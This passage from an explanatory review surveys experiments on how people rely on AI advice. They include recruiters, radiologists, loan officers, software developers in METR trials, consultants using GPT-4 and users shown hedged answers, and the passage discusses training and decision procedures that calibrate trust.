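Another way to make people careful is to put money at stake. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, three with financial stakes, on a total of 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

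The researchers chose details that people were unlikely to have described online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. Only some participants had access to its advice.

The first two experiments had no stakes. In one, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. In the other, they declined 44% without AI and 3% with it. The researchers counted blank answers and random typing as "I don't know", so part of the drop may have come from people who had nothing to write until the AI gave them something.

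In the other three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and neither gained nor lost by declining. The table shows the share of all questions that people declined and the share they answered correctly.

| Study | Declined without AI | Declined with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
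| 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with the AI answered more questions than people without it but gave fewer correct answers, so some must have replaced a right answer, or one they would have reached, with the AI's wrong one. People with the AI were also much more confident. In Study 2, the only one that measured confidence, their average rating without stakes was 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it.

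Adding stakes restored some of people's caution. In Study 3, people asked for advice an average of 4.5 times out of a possible six when there were stakes, compared with 5.3 when there were none. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, but stakes still doubled the share of questions people answered correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of stakes on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but they found no sign of this in any of the three studies. The effect of AI was large and the effect of stakes was modest, whether or not the other was present.

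Incentives may have worked better when people were reminded of them. In Study 2, the researchers explained the payments only at the start, and people did not decline significantly more questions. In Studies 3 and 4, a reminder accompanied every question, and people with AI did decline more. Study 2 also asked for confidence ratings, which could explain the difference if they encouraged guessing. Bonus pay had no effect in the emissions study by Beck and colleagues, but people there did not directly lose money for wrong answers.

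Even with money at stake, people with AI were not nearly cautious enough on these questions. In Study 3, they answered 16% correctly and 76% incorrectly, losing an average of 6 cents per question. People without AI lost about half a cent, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues show that participants failed to detect the AI's errors, but not that following its advice was unreasonable given what participants knew. They argue that people cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was almost always wrong. But participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions to make it fail. Someone who has usually received correct answers from AI has some reason to expect another, at least until she notices a problem.

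The design also cannot show whether caution is worthwhile in ordinary use, because the AI's advice was almost never right, so doubting it could only help or make no difference. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. The task would already be different with newer models, since GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question when the researchers tried them but were often right on the others.

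If the AI had been right 80% of the time, the same payments would have rewarded people for accepting its answers rather than saying "I don't know". A person who accepted every answer would have gained an average of 6 cents per question. By saying "I don't know", she would have given up that expected gain, unless she had some sign that the particular answer was wrong.

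## Studies of professionals working with AI

Professionals may judge AI advice better than online workers do because they know the subject and have seen many similar cases. Some researchers test this by hiring professionals to work on cases with known answers. Accuracy is then easy to score, but mistakes don't harm a real patient or job applicant. Others study decisions in a working business, where mistakes cost money but the right answer is harder to establish.

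### Recruiters with better and worse AI

People often cite an experiment with recruiters to show that we work harder with an AI we think is weaker. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to decide which of 44 applicants to interview for a software engineering job, judging them only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' maths, so he knew which applicants were good enough. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

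The recruiters judged four applications alone, then eight with an AI's recommendations and feedback on their decisions, and finally 32 without feedback. Only the last 32 counted towards the results. One group had no AI at any stage. The others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and the instructions gave each group its AI's true accuracy. We calculated the recruiters' figures in the table from the published estimates, which adjust for differences between recruiters.

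| Group | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Stronger AI | 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect AI | 100% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the stronger AI, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. They were also one point more accurate, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.52). They did better on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, scoring about 7.4 against 7.2, a borderline result (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with further adjustments). The paper's claim that a better AI made recruiters less accurate depends on this combined score.

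Some retellings exaggerate the study's claim. In his book *Co-Intelligence*, Ethan Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than even those with no AI. In the study, they did slightly better than the no-AI group on both measures, though the differences were not significant. The HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua is a postdoctoral fellow, presents the study as foundational and repeats its warning that people may follow a good AI "mindlessly".

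Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws the opposite lesson from the same numbers and concludes that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. Recruiters with the stronger AI would have scored 85% by accepting every recommendation, so their changes lowered their score by more than ten points. Those with the weaker AI did about as well as their AI alone. (Collins writes at one point that they too could have reached 85% by doing nothing, but that figure is for the stronger AI.)

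On this evidence, the recruiters with the stronger AI deferred to it too little. Even those with the perfect AI, who had read that it was right more than 99% of the time, overruled it in about 15% of cases and were wrong every time.

The paper also reports that recruiters followed the stronger AI in 74% of cases and the weaker one in 53%. Combined with the accuracy figures, these shares suggest that recruiters accepted about 48% of the stronger AI's wrong recommendations but only 5% of the weaker AI's. If so, the extra time may have made them much better at spotting mistakes, although they also rejected nearly a third of the weaker AI's right recommendations. But 5% is surprisingly low for people who were wrong 28% of the time on their own. The estimate is also sensitive to the AI's exact accuracy, and the weaker AI's mistakes may have been easier to notice.

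Collins also suspects that the wording of the instructions did more than the percentages to make the recruiters behave differently. The instructions said that the stronger AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". The eight practice cases would have taught recruiters little, since on average the weaker AI would make two mistakes in them and the stronger one just over one. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

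The experiment is therefore good evidence of an effect on effort, but it does not show that scepticism improves decisions, because the recruiters who expected less of their AI did have a worse one. The experiments with warnings are a better test of the effect of scepticism, because the researchers changed the message and kept the AI the same.

Dell'Acqua also offers a simpler version of the argument that low expectations encourage effort. In his model, a recruiter can either follow the AI or make an effort to find the right answer with certainty. Suppose she values being right at 1 and avoiding the effort at 0.2. She will make the effort only if she thinks the AI has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If the AI is right 85% of the time and she knows it, she follows it and is right equally often. If she wrongly believes it is right only 75% of the time, she does the work and is always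 right.

In this model, underestimating the AI can never make decisions worse, but only because the model assumes that effort never fails. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this assumption rules out an AI that is more accurate than the person using it. In his own experiment, however, the stronger AI was right 85% of the time, compared with 72% for recruiters working alone.

Experienced recruiters had this problem too. Those who reported considerable experience gained more from the weaker AI than less experienced recruiters did, but less from the perfect one. They were more inclined to use their own judgement, which helped only when the AI made mistakes they could correct. The study did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

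### Radiologists and overlapping evidence

Radiologists have far more training in reading X-rays than recruiters have in guessing maths scores. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with 227 radiologists that Martin later reanalysed to study self-knowledge. The radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from past patients' chest X-rays. The experiment randomly varied whether they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was an image classifier published in 2019 that used only the X-ray.

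Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored the answers against the average opinion of the expert panel. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI was not given, reduced their average error by 4%.

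The AI had no average effect on radiologists' accuracy because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Accuracy improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, but fell when its predictions were uncertain, in the middle of the range.

To explain this, the researchers compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence correctly. They used a model in which

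log odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Someone who weights both sources correctly has b and d equal to 1. In the best-fitting version, d was 0.88 and b was 0.26, so radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own reading. This mistake could not by itself have made the AI harmful, because someone who gives good evidence too little weight still adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but by too little.

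The harm came from a second mistake, in which the radiologists responded to the AI's prediction as if it were independent evidence. The AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so the radiologist has already considered much of what the AI detects. Danish physicians made a similar mistake with overlapping test results.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow, considers the other signs and puts this patient's chance at 10%. The AI then gives 40% because it has detected the same shadow. If its prediction were independent evidence, it would multiply the odds by six. With the typical weights, the radiologist would raise her estimate to about 19%. But if the AI's prediction reflects only what she has already considered, she should stay at 10%.

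The data fit this account. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, although they should have lowered them.

General scepticism would be a poor remedy, because radiologists would also lose the benefit of the AI's confident predictions. Only 16% of them thought the AI was inaccurate, and only 13% thought it was unlikely to help in clinical practice. They needed to know what the AI could add to their own reading, which they could not learn from a general opinion of its accuracy.

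Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction. They considered one condition at a time, mainly airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung), and set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per case. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. If it costs far more, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, but in most of these they should not see the AI's prediction. The most accurate division of cases also saves nearly half the cost of radiologists' time, compared with having them read every case unaided.

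If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist working with AI. The argument for having radiologists and AI work separately therefore depends on mistakes that training or better design might correct. In an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring suggests teaching people to combine probabilities, or training AI to focus on information that people are not already using.

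The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read their assigned cases as they did in the experiment. They might read them differently if they knew they were getting only cases where the AI's prediction was uncertain. The researchers leave open whether their conclusions apply to generative AI. A radiologist can question a chatbot about its reasoning, which could reveal the overlap or make the same evidence sound more convincing.

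### Lending decisions in the field

Loan officers decide whether real applicants get money, so their work provides field data on both useful and harmful disagreement with AI. *The Power of Disagreement*, published in *Management Science*, describes a field experiment in which loan officers reviewed an algorithm's recommendations. Tian Lu discusses the experiment in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*.

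By Lu's account, he and his colleagues varied whether loan officers could see the main factors behind each AI recommendation. Seeing them did not make the officers disagree with the AI much more often, but their disagreements became more selective and more likely to improve the decision. The university instead introduces the study as evidence that the officers did better when "encouraged to critically evaluate" the AI, and recommends a little scepticism.

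According to Lu, the officers did best when they overruled the algorithm because its reasons seemed to contradict each other. An algorithm might recommend refusing a loan while listing a steady income and a clean repayment record among its main factors. But too much disagreement made decisions worse. Lu calls the mechanism "not skepticism toward AI, but sensitivity to inconsistency".

The main benefit was that fewer creditworthy applicants missed out on loans, without a significant rise in risky approvals. The university's article does not give the size of this benefit. The overall improvement may have been modest, because the algorithm was already highly accurate and the gains came from a small number of cases, though a corrected refusal can matter a great deal to the applicant.

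*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the records of another lender, which serves small businesses. Its loan officers make the final decision after seeing an AI's recommendation. Officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used more "soft" information, such as what they might learn by talking to a shop owner. They added less when they showed algorithm aversion or mental fatigue.

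The study did not randomly assign aversion, so averse officers may also have been worse at their jobs in other ways. But the finding about soft information matches the result for clinical history in the radiology experiment. In both settings, professionals contributed most when they had information the AI lacked.

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank and found that giving a banker the final say over AI investment advice did not lower its quality. A bank may therefore be able to keep a person in charge, for accountability or because customers want it, without giving up accuracy.

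### Software developers and the speed of AI

Besides judging whether to accept a particular recommendation, professionals have to decide whether to use AI for a task at all, and their own experience can be a poor guide. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, has studied this in two trials with software developers (METR, 2026).

In the first study, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by about 20%. Although they were experts doing their own work, finishing the tasks did not correct their belief. They never saw how long the same task would have taken under the other condition.

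A sceptic would have been right about these developers at the time. But METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 47 new developers and ten from the original group. The table shows how access to AI changed task times. Negative figures mean that people worked faster.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
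| Ten of the original group, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later ranges include zero, so the second trial does not by itself prove that AI made anyone faster. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer avoided tasks he thought would take two hours with AI and twenty without. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from joining.

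These problems probably make AI look less useful than it was, because the missing people and tasks are the ones developers expected AI to help most. Those expectations could be wrong, as they were in the first trial. Still, after talking to participants, METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier.

A developer who read the 2025 result and decided that AI would slow her down on a familiar project would have had good evidence. If she kept that view through 2026, she would probably have been relying on a finding about tools she no longer used.

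Developers who were enthusiastic about AI in 2025 deserve little credit for being right if it saves them time now. They believed it was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and better tools may since have made that belief more accurate. They could still be badly wrong about how much time they save.

A later survey suggests how large those errors might be. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers and academics, how AI affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. For the value of their work, the median estimates were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because people may work faster on less important tasks, such as making an unnecessary chart.

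METR warns that such reports may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. The researchers could inspect public work in two of these cases, and they were confident that the claims were exaggerated. Only about 2% of those contacted by email replied, so enthusiasts may also be overrepresented.

METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They knew better than most that developers had overestimated AI in 2025, and the researchers weakly favour the view that this knowledge made the staff's answers more accurate. But the researchers also consider that the staff may have given the earlier result too much weight, or done work that AI helped with less. Nobody measured the staff's actual gains, so the survey can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

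## Trials of user training and work procedures

METR's staff knew that developers had overestimated how much AI helped them, but they could not work out from this which of their own tasks AI slowed down. An employer might hope to teach staff this in a training course, but courses on AI can have quite different aims, and a course that achieves one may not help with the others.

Suppose an insurer's staff decide whether claims are covered, with advice from an AI on each claim. The table lists four things the insurer could try to teach them, and the results that would show the teaching had worked.

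| Aim of the training | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|
| Lower trust in the AI generally | Staff accept less advice of every kind, and the errors they avoid would have cost more than the right answers they lose |
| Teach where the AI fails | Staff reject more advice on the kinds of claim it often gets wrong, and no more on other claims |
| Teach staff to judge their own knowledge | Their confidence moves closer to their accuracy, and they switch to the AI's answer more often when their own was wrong but not when it was right |
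| Build a habit of checking | Staff look up the policy more often and find more of the errors, in an acceptable amount of time |

If the insurer measures only how often staff accept wrong advice, a course that makes them doubt everything will look as good as one that teaches them where the AI fails. Researchers who tested general warnings mostly aimed to lower trust, with mixed results. Fewer have tried to teach people where an AI fails. Of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table, only two told people which kinds of task the AI was likely to get wrong.

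### Telling people where the AI fails

One of the two is reported in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). They recruited 225 online workers in the United States, later excluding 16, and gave each person one of three tasks: judging whether hotel reviews were genuine, sorting satellite images into ten classes, or identifying birds from ten species. Within each task, a third of the participants worked alone, a third saw labels from a mock AI, and a third saw the same labels and short descriptions of where the AI tended to fail.

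Everyone labelled 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary ones. The other ten were of two error-prone types, five of each, and the AI got two right on one type and one on the other. In the bird task, it confused two species of wren and two species of woodpecker. The descriptions appeared only beside these ten items and gave the AI's accuracy on the item's type, or how often it confused the two classes. The researchers told everyone who saw the AI's labels that it was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 73% of the 30 items.

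| Task | People working alone | Overall accuracy with the AI and descriptions | Effect of descriptions on error-prone items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 56% | About 14 points higher than alone | No clear effect |
| Satellite images | About 90% | No clear difference | No clear effect |
| Birds | Not far from the AI's 73% | About 8 points higher than alone | Clear improvement on woodpeckers |

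The entry for people identifying birds without AI help is too definite. Cabrera and colleagues plot that result without giving a number, and their other figures imply only that it was above about 65%.

The more useful comparison is between people who saw the descriptions and people who saw only the AI's labels. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between these groups in any task, although with about 23 people in each, the study could detect only large differences. The descriptions helped most clearly in the woodpecker task. When the AI's label was wrong, people who saw only the label did worse than people working alone, and the descriptions prevented this loss. Blanchard and colleagues therefore overstate the results when they write that the descriptions improved error checking and appropriate reliance in all three domains.

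In the hotel task, participants could have used the descriptions much better than they did. If an AI is right only 20% of the time on a question with two answers, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed it on the error-prone ones would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know what to do with advice that was probably wrong. Trainers may have to teach people what to do when an AI is likely to be wrong, as well as when to expect it.

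The descriptions may also have made people more willing to accept the AI's other answers. An answer without a description was 95% likely to be right, so the absence of a description was useful information. On the ordinary hotel reviews, compared with people who had no AI, those with the AI alone scored about 14 points higher and those who also had descriptions scored about 20 points higher. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant, but its direction is encouraging, because general doubt would have made people accept less advice on these reviews too.

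Participants' ratings of how helpful and trustworthy the AI was did not differ clearly between the groups. People may be able to use information about an AI's weaknesses without changing their general opinion of it. They may also need practice, since in the hotel task participants with descriptions started out no more accurate than those with the AI alone, then improved by about 0.6 percentage points per review.

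People in this test had an easier task than most trainees would, because the information appeared beside each item when they needed it. After a training course, staff have to remember the AI's weaknesses and recognise the cases they affect. Someone also has to find those weaknesses first, and check them again whenever the developer updates the model.

### Training consultants to use GPT-4

The other study, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), is an experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) worked with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in spring 2023. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary of what AI can do. AI can help with one task and cause mistakes in another that seems equally hard to a person.

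About half of the consultants developed a new shoe, from the first ideas to a press release, a task GPT-4 did well. The others advised a fictitious clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. Interviews with company insiders held details that changed the answer, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything the consultants needed. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply pasted in the materials.

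Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after training. The training was a 30-minute course, according to BCG's own account, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023). Consultants learned good ways to use GPT-4, saw them applied to a sample task, and tried them on a task they had just completed. Those about to do the brand case also saw an example of GPT-4 reasoning badly, and the trainers cautioned them against relying on it heavily for such work.

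| Outcome | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: quality out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand case: coherence out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Training slightly improved consultants' work on the shoe project but did not protect them from GPT-4's mistake in the brand case. Candelon and colleagues write that trained consultants did "considerably worse" than untrained ones, but in the published article the difference is about 11 points and could be due to chance (p = 0.08). We calculate from the article's figures that the effect of training plausibly lies between about 22 points worse and one point better, so a substantial benefit is unlikely, whether or not it did harm.

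Candelon and colleagues suspect that the course made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. Better prompts may also have produced more convincing arguments for the wrong brand. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations more coherent, even among the wrong ones. The consultants had good reason to try hard, since their performance could affect their bonuses and the top 20% were mentioned to their managers.

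The experiment cannot separate the effect of the warning from the effect of the prompting lessons. Spending most of a half-hour session showing people how to get more out of a tool may weaken a warning about it. No consultant did both the shoe project and the brand case, so the experiment also does not show whether training helped people rely on GPT-4 for one kind of work and not for another.

A course that persuaded everyone to avoid GPT-4 would probably have raised scores on the brand case and lowered them on the shoe project. In a randomised comparison, using GPT-4 led to large gains on the shoe project. Candelon and colleagues also found that the further consultants departed from GPT-4's draft, the lower their work tended to rank, though this is only a correlation. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that a new model can bring a task within the frontier, so a trainer should test an old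 example of failure before using it again.

### Learning from successes and failures

People can also learn about an AI by using it and finding out when it was right. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied this with 240 people, who each made 30 decisions. Participants used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Its accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. On each decision, participants either accepted the AI's output or acted independently, and the researchers tracked how accurate participants believed the AI to be.

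To calculate how far people should have changed their minds, the researchers compared them with someone who follows Bayes' rule. A common way to do this is to treat a person's first belief as if it came from a number of imagined cases. Then

new estimate = (imagined successes + observed successes) / (imagined cases + observed cases)

Suppose a participant thinks the AI is right 60% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it get six of ten cases right. If she then sees it get nine of ten right, her new estimate should be 15 out of 20, or 75%. Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, which in this example would leave her at about 67.5%. "Half as far" is approximate because the correct change depends on how firmly a participant held her first belief, which is hard to measure.

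This slow learning seems to conflict with the case of the parents who lost trust in a chatbot after a few strange answers. People may learn too little from ordinary successes and failures but overreact to bizarre ones.

Participants also carried beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Those whose final estimate for one task was ten points higher began the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Someone who finished the grammar task believing the AI was 90% accurate would therefore start the travel-planning task with an estimate nine to twelve points higher than someone who finished at 60%.

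Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because they expect a rational user to start afresh with each task. That standard seems too strict. If AI systems that are good at grammar also tend to be good at planning, a user can reasonably apply some of what she learns from one task to the other, and how much depends on how closely the two abilities are related. Doing so is still risky in practice, because a user may spend months learning how well a chatbot edits her emails and then rely on that experience when she asks it about tax.

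People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy largely determined whether they accepted its output. The role of self-confidence is less clear. According to the abstract, more confident people relied on the AI less, even when they thought it equally accurate, but according to the introduction, confidence did not predict reliance once beliefs about the AI's accuracy were held constant. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether training people to judge their own knowledge would change how they use AI. The simulation by Caplin and colleagues did not test this either.

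People with higher AI literacy started with higher expectations of the AI. Literacy was not randomly assigned, but the result is a reason not to assume that teaching people about AI will make them more sceptical. A trial of a literacy course should report how often people accept correct advice separately from how often they accept incorrect advice, because higher expectations could reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance at the same time.

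### Procedures that depend less on attitude

An employer can also change the order of work instead of trying to change what staff believe. Cognitive forcing makes people think about a case before they see or accept the AI's advice, for example by having them give their own answer first. In a study covered by Blanchard and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing on nutrition decisions, with some of the AI's suggestions being wrong. They measured how often people disagreed with the AI and how accurate their decisions were.

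Answering first ensures that a person has considered the case, but not that she uses the advice well. Berger and colleagues found in their reanalysis that people who disagree with correct advice usually keep their own answer. Committing to an answer may even make them more inclined to defend it. Extra thinking also takes time, as Bo and colleagues found with their "implicit answer".

Berger and colleagues propose a procedure in which nobody has to decide whether to trust the AI. They call it the hybrid confirmation tree, and it works as follows:

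1. A person and an AI judge the same case independently.
2. If they agree, their shared answer becomes the decision.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, and that person's answer becomes the decision.

Let h be the accuracy of each person and p the accuracy of the AI, and suppose that their errors are unrelated. For a question with two answers,

accuracy = h·p + h·(1 − p)·h + (1 − h)·p·h

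The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person resolves correctly. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the procedure is right in 82.6% of cases and needs a second person in 38% of them.

To compare this procedure with ordinary AI advice, Berger and colleagues used the ten datasets from their reanalysis, which contain decisions by 1,229 people. They paired the answers of people who had worked without AI, then calculated the decision the procedure would have produced for every possible pair. The procedure was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, with an average gain of about 4.5 points.

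The gain came from cases in which the first person was wrong and the AI was right. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of these cases, while people who received the advice directly switched to it in 34%. But the procedure did worse when the AI was wrong, because people working independently often made the same mistakes as the AI. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answers 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received the advice directly.

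Overall, accuracy with the procedure was 10.4 points higher than with ordinary advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points lower when it was wrong. If these differences held for another AI, the procedure would improve accuracy only if that AI was right more than about 53% of the time. Even with an accurate AI, an organisation might reject the procedure if accepting wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

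Simply following the AI would have settled disagreements correctly in about 21 of every 100 decisions. We calculate from the pooled averages that the second person would also have done so in about 21, so on average the procedure did no better than following the AI. It is more attractive where people are good at the task or where a person has to approve the decision. In the fake-review dataset, where people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, the formula gives the procedure an accuracy of only about 69%.

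The choice of second person makes a large difference. In five datasets, Berger and colleagues could rank people by how well they did without AI. When the first person was weak, the procedure beat ordinary advice by 17 points if the second was strong, but did one point worse if the second was also weak. Organisations should therefore probably give the disagreements to their best staff. The procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, which is considerable extra work.

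Berger and colleagues also compared the procedure with 16 versions of AI advice that came with an explanation. The procedure was more accurate in 11 of these comparisons, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. Those three all used the fake reviews.

These results were calculated from past decisions, not from a trial of the procedure at work. Staff who know that someone else will settle disagreements might take less care. A second person settling a disagreement on a yes-or-no question can work out the AI's answer from the first person's, so the organisation would have to hide both answers to keep the second judgement independent.

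### A worked training session

The insurer could combine several of these ideas. Suppose its AI is right on 80% of claims and makes most of its mistakes on policies that changed partway through the year. A trainer selects 80 closed claims for which specialists have established the correct outcomes, and uses the AI's actual advice on each. She divides them into 40 for practice and 40 for a test, each with 32 right and eight wrong recommendations.

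For each practice claim, a trainee decides whether it is covered and records how confident she is. She then sees the AI's advice and makes a final decision. The trainer shows her the correct outcome and the policy terms that determine it. At the end of the practice set, they review the results by type of claim so that she can see where the AI failed and where her confidence misled her. She then completes the test set in the same way but without feedback.

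The next table shows a trainee's practice results and two hypothetical results on the test.

| | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice claims | 5 of 8 | 5 of 32 | 30 of 40 |
| Test, if she has become more doubtful of everything | 3 of 8 | 11 of 32 | 26 of 40 |
| Test, if she has learned where the AI fails | 3 of 8 | 4 of 32 | 33 of 40 |

Over-reliance falls by the same amount in both test results, but under-reliance more than doubles in one and falls slightly in the other. Even in the better result, she gets only 33 claims right, one more than the 32 she would get right by accepting all the advice.

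Practice advice should be wrong about as often as the AI's real advice, because trainees may otherwise learn the wrong amount of doubt. If half of it were wrong, rejecting a lot of advice would raise trainees' scores in training but cause mistakes at work. A realistic mix is difficult to arrange for a very accurate AI, because if it were wrong on only 2% of claims, a set of 40 would contain about one error. The trainer could add more errors, tell trainees that she has done so, and use the break-even formula to adjust their scores to the real rate. With an AI that is wrong on 2% of claims, the trainee in the last row would get about 87% of claims right, compared with 98% if she accepted everything.

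Eight wrong recommendations are also too few to measure how often one trainee accepts wrong advice. A trainee who accepts four of them might have a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. A group's results are more informative, since 25 trainees would make 200 decisions on wrong advice.

The evidence for the different parts of the session varies.

| Part of the session | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|
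| Learning where the AI fails | Tested by Cabrera and colleagues, with a clear benefit on one type of error; remembering it after a course is inferred |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Tested as a form of cognitive forcing; its value in this session is inferred |
| Feedback on each claim | Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs about accuracy improve, but slowly; better detection of wrong advice is inferred |
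| Recording confidence | Useful for measuring self-knowledge; any improvement from practice is inferred |
| A realistic mix of right and wrong advice | Inferred from the break-even condition |
| Separate scores for over-reliance and under-reliance | Established as a measure; the benefit of showing trainees their scores is inferred |

To test the whole session, the insurer could randomly assign half its staff to receive feedback on the practice claims and the other half to do the same claims without feedback. Swapping the practice and test claims for some trainees would keep the insurer from mistaking an easier test for an effect of the training. A second test a month later, on new claims, would show whether staff still recognise the policies that the AI gets wrong.

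## Experiments on how the assistant presents its answers

An assistant could mark its doubtful answers, so that users don't have to remember where it fails or distrust everything it says. Suppose it gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and marks 25 as uncertain. If it marks them at random, about five of the 25 will be wrong. If the marks are informative, 15 might be. A user who checked only the marked answers could then catch three-quarters of the errors instead of one-quarter. A fixed disclaimer is the same on every answer, so it can't help users choose which ones to check.

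### Saying "I'm not sure"

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people respond to such marks. The researchers asked 404 online workers in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine but taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

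For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For a second group, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A third group saw answers without hedges, and a fourth had no AI.

| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matches the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
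| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Reported doing their own web search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |
| Willingness to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by about nine percentage points. Because the AI was right exactly half the time, we can use the first two rows to estimate how often people accepted right and wrong answers. Acceptance of wrong answers fell from about 67% to 52%, while acceptance of right answers stayed above 90%. These figures are approximate because the published averages come from a statistical model. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers also attributed the gain to less over-reliance.

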